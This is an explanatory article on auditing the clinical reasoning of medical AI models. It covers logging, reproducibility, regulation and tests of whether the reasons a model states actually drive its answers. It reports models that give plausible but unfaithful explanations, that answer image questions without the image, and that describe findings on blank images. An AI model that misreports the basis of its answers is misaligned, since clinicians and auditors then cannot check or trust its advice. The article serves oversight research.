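# Auditing the clinical reasoning of AI systems

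## What it means to audit clinical reasoning

An audit of clinical reasoning examines how a person or system reached a medical decision. Hospitals have long examined human care this way, usually by reviewing a patient's record after something went wrong. The same kind of examination now applies to AI systems that propose diagnoses, tests and treatments and give reasons for them. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An auditor checks whether a recommendation was right, what it was based on, and whether that basis would be valid for the next patient.

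In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave five models a question from a *New England Journal of Medicine* diagnostic quiz. The question showed a photograph of a patient and asked "What is the diagnosis?", with five diseases to choose from. All five models correctly chose dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin. The researchers then deleted the photograph, leaving only the question and the five disease names. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini still chose dermatomyositis, and chose it again after the researchers shuffled the options. GPT-4o declined to answer, and o3 switched to a different disease.

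Someone marking only the answers would give full credit to a response the model could produce without seeing the patient's photograph. The quiz is public, so the models may have seen the question during training, or they may have guessed correctly from the list of options. Deleting the photograph does not prove that the models ignored it when they had it. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with a picture of endocarditis, a heart infection that can mark the skin, GPT-5 correctly changed its answer. But when they used a picture of porphyria, a metabolic disorder, four of the five models, including GPT-5, still answered dermatomyositis. Those four would have misdiagnosed a real patient with porphyria, even though they had answered the original question correctly. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced, but a correct answer from any model still leaves it uncertain what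 the model based that answer on.

The problem predates language models. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes image classifiers that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier scores well on images that include many treated patients, but it is least reliable for untreated patients, who have the greatest need for a diagnosis.

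### How clinicians reason

Clinical reasoning is the process of getting from a patient's complaint to a decision about care. *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI* (Yi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which physicians interpret incomplete information, form hypotheses, gather more data and revise. A simplified case from *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for recording AI reasoning in a fixed format, illustrates the parts of this process. A patient has a persistent cough, weight loss and blood-tinged sputum, and a scan shows a mass in the lung.

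The clinician starts by summarising the problem in about a sentence. This summary determines which diseases come to mind. If it omits the weight loss, for example, an infection looks more likely. The clinician then lists the diseases that could explain the findings, which here would include both lung cancer and infection. This list is called the differential diagnosis. The clinician weighs each finding for and against each disease, then picks tests that would distinguish between them. An earlier scan, blood markers of infection and a biopsy would all help. The clinician revises the list in light of the results. It makes sense to choose a treatment only after establishing the diagnosis and the stage (how far a cancer has spread).

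Weighing is hard to audit because a finding's weight depends on the diagnosis being considered. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, sort findings by their role relative to one diagnosis. A finding may support that diagnosis, support a competitor, count against it, shift the background odds or have no bearing at all. A rash, for example, is good evidence for lupus but has no bearing on a groin hernia. In tests of five small open models, they found cases where "no recent travel" raised support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder on which the absence of travel has no clear bearing. But their medical reviewers judged 111 of 130 sampled patterns of evidence use valid and 11 invalid, even though the sample deliberately over-represented suspicious patterns.

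Two errors in this loop come up throughout the literature. Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early impression, so that later findings shift the judgement too little, as when a clinician reads every later result as a sign of cancer because the scan came first. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence justifies it, for example by starting cancer treatment without a biopsy. The errors often occur together, but they call for different remedies, since an anchored clinician may order every appropriate test and still misread the results.

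AI systems produce outputs that look much like these errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of a language-model assistant in African primary care, describes the case of a five-year-old with a month of runny nose and snoring. The model's advice focused on sinusitis and left out enlarged adenoids, which can also block a child's nose. Assessors rated the handling of alternatives as strong in 83% of responses and as partial or incomplete in 15%. Researchers led by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 language models on clinical scenarios and found that they often failed to produce a usable list of candidate diagnoses, even though their final diagnoses could be highly accurate. However, a short list doesn't show why it is short. The advice about the five-year-old would read the same whether enlarged adenoids never entered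 the model's computation or entered it and were dropped.

Human reasoning is not fully visible either. Yi and colleagues stress that a clinical note is a compressed and selective account, shaped by time pressure and billing, and that physicians rely on judgement they cannot fully put into words. It would therefore be a mistake to demand complete transparency from AI systems when no doctor meets that standard. But a colleague can question a doctor, and shared training gives that colleague some idea of how doctors go wrong. Neither safeguard transfers easily to a language model.

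### How a language model produces reasons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From all the tokens so far, including the instructions and the patient's details, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. If the prompt asks for step-by-step work, or if developers have trained the model to reason before answering, the model produces a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) before its answer. The trace can influence the answer because each token depends on everything before it. But the model also draws directly on the case details and on associations stored in its weights during training, and these may determine the answer whatever the trace contains. An explanation that a user requests only after the answer has appeared cannot have produced that answer.

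The way models are trained gives a further reason for caution. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) outlines the usual sequence. Developers start with a model trained on a vast body of text and fine-tune it on examples paired with correct outputs. People then rank alternative responses, a second network learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the model towards responses that score well. The rankers see only the text, not the computation behind it, so a persuasive account can earn a high score even if it has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Sim and Chen distinguish the "reasoning outcome", meaning the conclusion, from the "reasoning behaviour", meaning the logic leading to it, and they found remarkably few medical studies of reasoning behaviour.

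### Faithful reasons and plausible reasons

An explanation is plausible to the degree that its stated reasons convince a reader, and faithful to the degree that those reasons produced the answer. The computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew this distinction in 2020. As *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) recounts, they argued that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement. A clinician's approval of an explanation is therefore evidence only that it is plausible.

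Suppose a model given the quiz photograph had pointed to a violet rash on the eyelids, a classic sign of dermatomyositis. A dermatologist would find this explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the answer in fact came from a memorised quiz item. The explanation "the published answer to this question is dermatomyositis" would then be faithful but medically worthless. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports something close to the first case. When researchers replaced the heart tracing in a question about a heart attack with a blank image, several models confidently described abnormalities on the missing tracing.

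Whether a model's explanation is medically correct is a separate question from whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* reports that GPT-4V, an early image-reading model, gave flawed rationales in 35.5% of the cases it answered correctly. That figure measures medical errors in the explanations but doesn't show whether the flawed reasoning produced the answers, since a model can faithfully report a bad reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) draw a comparison with a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams until a case depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing.

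Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate on its merits, instead of a report of what happened inside the model. This is useful for a single decision. If the explanation cites a low potassium result, the doctor can check it against the chart. But an unfaithful explanation, one that misreports how the model reached its answer, may leave out the cue that drove the answer, and the doctor then cannot check that cue. It is also a poor guide to the next case, in which the cited reason may be present and the hidden cue absent. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Plausibility also varies with the reader. As they point out, technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw.

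Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies such as ablation, which means removing one element of the input or the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about faithfulness.

### What is open to inspection, and to whom

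The stated reasons are only one of five layers that an auditor might examine. Another is the inputs and sources, which are the patient data, instructions and reference documents given to the model. Many apparent reasoning failures could start there, for instance when a laboratory result never reaches the system. Auditors can also work from a structured representation, which records reasoning in named fields, steps or links that people and software can check part by part. *TRACE* is one such format, and *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses another.

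A fourth layer is the model's internal computations. Examining them can expose a shortcut that no written explanation mentions, such as relying on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to break a network's activity on chest X-rays into separate features. It scores features from 0, for real evidence of a collapsed lung, to 10, for a drain or some other misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such methods demand advanced expertise.

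The last layer is the trajectory, the ordered series of decisions that one system makes on one case. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* that a system can get the diagnosis at discharge right and still omit an anti-clotting drug on the first day, or plan prematurely to send a high-risk patient home. An audit that checks only the final diagnosis misses both faults.

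Access to these layers is uneven. The table gives the usual position, which contracts, privacy law and product design can all alter.

| Layer | Treating clinician | Hospital investigator | Outside researcher | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | The chart, but rarely the exact text sent to the model | Yes, if the hospital or vendor keeps logs | Only for test cases or records released for research | What the service retains |
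| Stated reasons | Whatever the product displays | Whatever the logs hold | Whatever the model returns in tests | The full trace |
| Structured representation | Only if the product shows one | Can request one or build one from logs | Can build one from test outputs | Can design the system to produce one |
| Internal computations | No | Rarely | Only for models with downloadable weights | Yes |
| Series of decisions | The part of the stay they attend | Yes, along with what happened to the patient | By replaying past cases | Rarely with the patient's outcome |

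No single party has access to everything. The developer can inspect the inside of the model but seldom learns what happened to the patient, while the hospital can follow the patient but can't inspect the model. Researchers also have trouble getting access to both models and patient records. Chen and colleagues ran proprietary models on de-identified records from one hospital, but the permissions on a second set of records limited them to models they could host themselves.

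### Learning from errors without looking for culprits

Hospitals already have routines for drawing general lessons from single errors. The simplest is the incident report, a short account that staff file after an event that harmed a patient or could have. Staff can also report a near-miss, an error that did no harm because of luck or because someone caught it, such as a tenfold overdose that a nurse notices before giving it. After a serious event, a hospital team may carry out a root cause analysis. The team rebuilds the timeline from records and interviews and keeps asking why each step happened until it finds causes it can change, such as two drugs with nearly identical labels on the same shelf. A morbidity and mortality review is a case conference in which clinicians reconstruct an adverse event without blaming anyone, then assign changes to prevent a similar one.

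Hospitals leave blame out for practical reasons. Staff who expect punishment stop reporting errors, so the hospital no longer learns about them. Competent people also make the same mistakes under the same conditions. If the hospital replaces the nurse who picked up the wrong drug but leaves the two labels side by side, the next nurse may make the same mistake. One case rarely shows which conditions matter, but ten similar reports may all involve the same shelf. Hospitals still handle recklessness through separate disciplinary procedures.

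The argument for seeking patterns is, if anything, stronger with AI. Reprimanding a model does nothing, and blaming the doctor who accepted its advice leaves the model unchanged for every other doctor who uses it. The cause of an error may also lie outside the model, in a broken data feed or a screen that hides uncertainty. And because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, a single bad answer is weak evidence of a persistent fault. For these reasons, researchers have begun to adapt the morbidity and mortality review to AI failures.

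People who review a case afterwards are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Chen and colleagues, who liken their audit to a retrospective case review, tell the assessor the patient's final diagnosis because it exposes risks that went unnoticed during care. But they require the assessor to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time and to accept any clinically defensible alternative.

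These routines are especially likely to miss right answers reached for bad reasons. Such cases resemble near-misses, but nobody catches an error or files a report because the case seems to have gone well. Finding them requires reviewing successful cases too. When Chen and colleagues did this with cardiology admissions at a teaching hospital, 55.2% of the AI trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis had included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. Potential harm here means the harm expected if staff had followed the advice. The systems worked on past records, so no patient was exposed to it.

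## Which records of an AI recommendation can be examined

A hospital can review a case that seemed to go well only if it routinely keeps the necessary records. There is no widely adopted standard for recording AI advice. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, point out that an electronic health record's audit log captures activity in the chart but not the use of AI models. They propose a protocol called MedLog, which creates a record each time a model runs, and have tried it in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States.

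To reconstruct a single recommendation, an investigator needs eight kinds of record.

| Record | What it should hold | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data supplied | The exact values and notes sent to the model, with their times | Whether the model misread a result or never received it |
| Prompt and system instructions | The user's question, plus the hidden text that the vendor or hospital adds to every request | Whether an instruction such as "give one diagnosis" narrowed the answer |
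| Model version and settings | The exact version, the sampling settings and any tools switched on | Which other patients received advice from the same faulty version |
| Retrieved sources | The passages the system looked up, with their dates | Whether the model misread a guideline or read an outdated one |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote before its answer | Whether the right diagnosis came up in writing and then dropped out |
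| Output | The complete answer, as the model returned it | Whether the error arose in the model or in software that processed its answer |
| Screen display | What the clinician could see, including anything folded away | Whether the clinician had a chance to notice a warning |
| Clinician's response | What the clinician accepted, changed or ordered, and when | Whether the advice affected care |

MedLog covers most of this list. When a model call begins, the software sends a first message to a central store with the time, the model version, the user, the patient and the inputs. Later messages carry the same event number and add the output, the clinician's feedback and, where possible, what happened to the patient. Because the first message is sent before the model answers, a record exists even if the model crashes. Storing the reasoning trace is optional, and a hospital can do it for every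 call, for a random sample, or only when there is some sign of risk.

Noori and colleagues' Swiss pilot shows why a record of the inputs matters. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON predicts circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average risk score was 0.18 when the last blood lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order more tests when they are worried, so a lack of recent tests lowered its estimate of risk. Earlier testing had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded the time points with missing measurements. A doctor at the bedside would have seen a low, reassuring score. The researchers found the problem because they could recover the age of each test result from the logs,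 as well as its value. BEACON isn't a language model, but the same fault could affect any system that reads a chart.

Bern also shows why hospitals should keep a separate record of what appears on the screen. BEACON raised 16.5% of its alarms in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the hospital stopped passing those alarms on to them. An investigator who had only a log of outputs would still see the alarms and might wrongly conclude that doctors had ignored them.

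The clinician's response is harder to interpret. In the Vietnamese pilot, which monitored tetanus patients, the software classed an alert as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it and "ignored" otherwise. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts for the sickest patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that staff may have been tired of alerts, unsure what they meant, or already aware that the patient was deteriorating, but an auditor can't tell which from a record of clicks.

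A bare record of the human decision is still useful. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on AI oversight, describes a Medicare pilot in which AI screens requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. These were payment decisions, not diagnoses, but the same calculation would work for any tool whose log includes both the AI's output and the final decision.

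### Why a rerun may not reproduce the answer

An investigator who gives the model the case again to make up for incomplete records may well get a different answer from the original.

An AI system can give different answers to the same prompt, partly because of sampling. The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model computes. If the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.6 and "embolism" 0.4, about four runs in ten will continue with embolism, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the two options, from 3:2 to 9:4, so embolism would appear in about three runs in ten.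 At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Runs can still differ, because servers process many customers' requests together and the batch size can change the rounding enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

Noori and colleagues measured this variation at University of California San Diego Health, where a language model reads charts to answer questions for a sepsis quality report. The system asks the model each question several times and takes the majority answer. On average, pairs of runs agreed 95.4% of the time. Agreement was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant, but 88.4% on severe sepsis and 86.4% on infection, which the model had to judge from free-text notes. For 36.6% of patients, the runs disagreed at least once on whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital. Agreement is probably lower for open-ended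 diagnoses, which leave more room for variation than these short-answer questions.

The system may also have changed since the original run. Providers often offer dated versions of a model that stay fixed, along with a general name that points to the current version. A hospital that logs only the general name may not know which version produced a given recommendation. A vendor can also edit the hidden instructions or update the search index without changing the model. Once a provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can run it again unless its weights are public.

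Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend documenting how a system prepares its data as well as which model version it uses. They also suggest that a system combining clinical notes with vital signs should have a planned fallback for when the notes are unavailable. The log then has to show whether the fallback was active, because the model works from much less information during a fallback.

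Charts also change after the AI gives its advice, as when a laboratory corrects a result or a doctor finishes a note the next morning. If an investigator reruns the case from today's chart, the model may receive information that didn't exist at the time. MedLog lets a hospital store a reference to the data instead of a copy, which reduces the privacy risk. But the reference helps only if the chart system can return the data as they were at the time of the recommendation.

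Reruns help estimate how often an error occurs, but they can't establish what happened in the original run. Running the preserved input fifty times, for example, gives a hospital a rough error rate for that case, which it needs when deciding whether to keep using the tool.

### How much of the reasoning providers show

A model's developer can store the full reasoning trace, but customers often receive less. OpenAI hid the trace of its first reasoning model, o1, when it released the model in September 2024. It showed users a summary instead, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. During 2025, Google and Anthropic also moved to summaries for their main models, although Anthropic offered full traces to some customers on request. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, returned the whole trace through its paid service. It also published the weights of its R1 model, and anyone who runs a downloadable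 model can keep everything it writes. Having the full trace matters to an audit because a summary may leave out a diagnosis that the model mentioned briefly and then dropped. Providers change these terms between releases, so a hospital has to check them for the version it uses.

Clinical AI systems differ in what they display. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, gives answers with linked references to the medical literature. Google's AMIE, a research system for clinical conversations, shows more. In *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny says it displays a step-by-step analysis of the concerns and options it considered, along with citations to clinical guidelines. Zohny calls this "reasoning transparency" and distinguishes it from insight into how the model works internally. The displayed analysis may still not reflect how the model reached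 its answer, and only experiments can test whether it does.

### What a citation lets a clinician check

When AMIE advised on a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour that can cause dangerously high blood pressure, it cited a guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Without any knowledge of AI, a clinician can open the link and check that the guideline exists, is current and supports the advice. The clinician can also judge whether the guideline applies to this patient, who may be pregnant or have another condition it excludes. Zohny suggests that the guideline citations may deserve more weight than the appearance of careful deliberation, because the citations allow a clinician to verify and contest the advice.

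That seems right for a decision about one patient, but a citation leaves a lot unverified. The model may have reached its advice before finding a source to match it. The system may also have retrieved a conflicting guideline and left it out. A clinician can catch a wrong citation by opening it, but would need the retrieval log or a separate search to find an omitted guideline. An accurate citation also doesn't confirm that the patient has the tumour, or that the blood pressure reading sent to the model was correct. Links from the advice to the entries in the patient's chart would help a clinician check the reading. As Zohny notes, guidelines themselves change, vary between settings and don't cover every case.

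### What the law requires

In the United States, some decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device on the condition that a clinician can check the basis for its advice. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, the regulator, interprets it. The software must meet four conditions:

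- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as notes, single test results or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January. It now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this a significant departure from the 2022 version, which expected more than one option. The change makes sense when the alternatives really are remote,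 but it means a clinician may not see which alternatives the software ruled out.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the condition on independent review. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA already distinguishes some of its examples by urgency. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can avoid device requirements, but one that uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours can't. Another National Law Review article advises developers to show the relevant patient-specific information and what is known and unknown. The exemption therefore depends on what a clinician can review when making the decision, whether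 or not anyone keeps a record of it.

A separate US rule does require documentation, but it is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified products that supply predictive tools have had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who developed and funded the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that a plain-language description had to be available to users on the screen or through a link. In a letter to ONC about the plan to remove these "model cards", the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

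ONC finalized the HTI-5 rule in October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. GAO's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as the main effective date, with a few provisions taking effect on 1 January 2027.

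ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and that some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. The commenters' case is stronger. Many decision-support tools fall outside FDA device review, so ONC is partly relying on a check that doesn't apply to them. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, which cuts 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so it is weak evidence of what the cards cost.

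Source attributes describe a model as a whole, so investigators cannot use them to reconstruct a single recommendation, but they can help explain a pattern investigators have already found. BEACON, for instance, predicted circulatory failure less accurately for women than for men, scoring 0.81 against 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A description of the training data is an obvious place to look first for the cause. American hospitals that want this information from vendors will now have to require it in their contracts.

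The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their life (Article 12). Developers must give hospitals enough information to interpret the output, including how to collect and read the logs (Article 13). Both developers and hospitals must keep any logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). But the Act doesn't specify that a medical log must contain the prompt, the retrieved sources or the reasoning trace. The six-month minimum is also short for medicine, where a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

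These duties don't yet apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date of the amendments that postponed them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include tools for emergency patient triage, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

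Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes a European Commission proposal of December 2025 that would have exempted medical devices from most of the Act. The July amendments instead left devices directly subject to its requirements, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, confirms. The Commission can still limit requirements that duplicate device law, so the logging duties could change again before 2028. These duties also depend on a product's intended purpose, so they may not cover a general chatbot that a doctor consults on their own initiative.

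### How much to keep

Few legal requirements are in force, so hospitals largely decide for themselves what to store. Privacy is the most serious reason to store less. A single prompt may contain a patient's entire history, so a log of prompts becomes a second copy of the chart that someone could steal. The log also records how individual clinicians behave, and fear of blame could distort it as it distorts incident reporting. Clinicians may avoid the tool or click on alerts just to look diligent. Noori and colleagues recommend restricting access by role, storing references instead of raw data where possible, and deleting detailed material sooner than summaries.

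Vendors worry that competitors could use full traces to train their own models and copy hidden instructions that may have taken months to develop. This justifies limiting who reads the traces and instructions, but not discarding them. A contract could require the vendor to keep both for a fixed period and show them to an investigator, in confidence, after a serious event.

The records can also be too numerous for any committee to read in full. In Bern, 212 patients generated 223,840 records in 114 days, or more than 1,000 per patient. Software can search them for patterns such as BEACON's falling risk scores, but someone has to maintain that software and act on what it finds.

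A reasonable compromise is to keep a compact record of every call to the model and a full trace of only some calls. Signs of risk can trigger the full trace, as MedLog allows, but triggers alone would miss many correct answers reached for bad reasons. Also tracing a random sample of calls would catch some of those answers. If storage or privacy rules force a choice, the inputs and the model version should take priority, because an investigator can ask a model for a new explanation later but may be unable to recover a laboratory value that someone has since overwritten.

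## Testing whether the stated reasons drive the answer

An investigator who has the original input can test a model's stated reasons in three main ways: removing a finding the model cited, planting a misleading hint to see whether the model mentions it, or editing the model's reasoning before it answers. The first two methods work on any model that accepts text. The strictest form of editing needs a model with downloadable weights, because the investigator has to write words into the model's own output.

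### Removing a cited finding

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Halimat Afolabi, Zainab Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and had to support every step with an exact quotation from the question. For each step in turn, the researchers replaced its quotation with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they counted the step as causal.

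One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and white blood cells that contain large pockets of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The researchers removed the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". Because the model still had this information, an unchanged answer would not be evidence that the infections were irrelevant to its choice.

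Removing a step changed the answer, on average, 10% of the time for ChatGPT, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated steps often do not drive the prediction. They support this with a measure called causal net flip, which is the damage rate minus the rescue rate. The damage rate is the average share of removals that made the answer wrong, among questions the model first answered correctly. The rescue rate is the average share of removals that made the answer right, among questions the model first answered wrongly. Net flip was negative for all three models (−0.28 for ChatGPT, −0.16 for Gemini and −0.04 for Claude), and the researchers infer that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them.

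That inference is wrong because the two rates apply to very different numbers of questions. Multiplying each rate by its number of questions gives the average effect of one removal per question.

| Model | First answered correctly | Damage rate | Correct answers lost | First answered wrongly | Rescue rate | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 4.6 | 8 | 31% | 2.5 |
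| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 9.5 | 14 | 14% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 8.0 | 11 | 22% | 2.4 |

Every model lost more correct answers than it gained. Accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 84% for Gemini and from 86% to 78% for Claude. (The paper's text gives Claude's fall as one point, but its results table gives eight, which fits the calculation above.) ChatGPT's net flip is the only one whose confidence interval excludes zero, and its rescue rate is based on eight questions. Those eight probably include some on which the model was undecided, and a second attempt at such a question may reach the right answer even if nothing is missing.

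### The causal faithfulness score

Bolla and colleagues used a similar procedure on 150 MedQA questions and six models, five of them with downloadable weights. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers deleted the explicit mention of one concept from the question and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score (CFS) is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

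CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q∖c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here q is the question, m is the model, and C is the set of concepts the model cited. A(q) is the model's answer to the full question, and A(q∖c) is its answer after the researchers remove concept c. A score of 1 means every removal changed the answer, and 0 means none did.

The worked example concerns a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect in which a single large vessel leaves the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what an evaluation would most likely find, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts. Removing the facial features or the mother's substance use left the answer unchanged. Removing the heart defect, "DiGeorge syndrome" or "hypoparathyroidism" changed it. Three of the five concepts therefore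 counted as causal, giving a score of 0.60.

Across all models and questions, 23.3% of cited concepts were causal. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox, and suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language. They also found that models scored lower on questions they answered more consistently (correlation −0.466), and read this as a sign of stable shortcuts.

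The newborn example gives reason to doubt these readings. The case as printed in the paper does not mention DiGeorge syndrome, which the model inferred, or hypoparathyroidism, which is essentially its answer, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted to test them. The same model also changed its answer to this question on one of three rewordings that were meant to keep every clinical detail. Instability in the model's answers may therefore explain much of a 0.60 score on such a question.

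### When several findings each suffice

Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack, and a sharply raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A doctor might diagnose a heart attack from any two of these findings. A test that removes one finding at a time would then leave the diagnosis unchanged and count all three as non-causal, even though the doctor used them all.

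*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) states this objection formally. If a model has k independent lines of reasoning and each is enough to reach the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them. The others still produce the answer, so real reasoning looks decorative. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting a single step of a model's reasoning had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, and attributes this to redundancy. Exam questions probably make the problem worse, since their writers often include several clues to the same diagnosis.

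Redundancy may even cause faithful reasoning to score lower than unfaithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared a step-removal score with human judgements of reasoning traces on logic, algebra, general knowledge and biology questions. Given one trace that people had judged faithful and one judged unfaithful, the score ranked the pair correctly 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among traces that ended in a correct answer, the faithful ones scored 0.230 on average and the unfaithful ones 0.405. A plausible explanation is that a model that has solved a problem can work it out again when a step is missing.

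Human judgement is an imperfect standard here, because people can't see the computation either. But Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in traces where they had planted a hint and so knew what had changed the answer. Their human labels also conflict with the correctness paradox, since people judged 45% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. These results make redundancy a serious rival explanation for the low scores of correct answers, though they don't refute Bolla and colleagues, because the two studies used different questions and removed different things.

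A better test removes findings in combination. If the answer stays the same when every cited finding is removed, it didn't depend on any of them, and an auditor can look for whatever else supports it. The number of runs grows quickly, because five findings have 31 combinations and each needs several runs. Afolabi and colleagues describe their single-step results as a lower bound on causal influence and recommend multi-step removal. Bolla and colleagues also recommend removing several concepts together.

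### When the answer changes anyway

Redundancy makes stated reasons look less causal than they are. Random variation makes them look more causal, because an unstable model will sometimes change its answer by chance after a removal that had no effect. Rerunning the unaltered question and counting how often the answer changes would control for this. Neither Afolabi and colleagues nor Bolla and colleagues report this control for their ablation results.

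In a separate test of consistency, Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times without alteration. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how often two unaltered runs disagree. If a model gives its most common answer with probability p, the probability of disagreement is between 1 − p and 1 − p², depending on how the other answers are spread.

| Model | Answer consistency | Expected change with nothing removed | Change after removing a cited concept |
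|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | 0.73 | 27–47% | 28% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.83 | 17–31% | 28% |
| MiniMax | 0.91 | 9–17% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 8–15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 | 8–15% | 33% |
| MedGemma | 0.96 | 4–8% | 23% |

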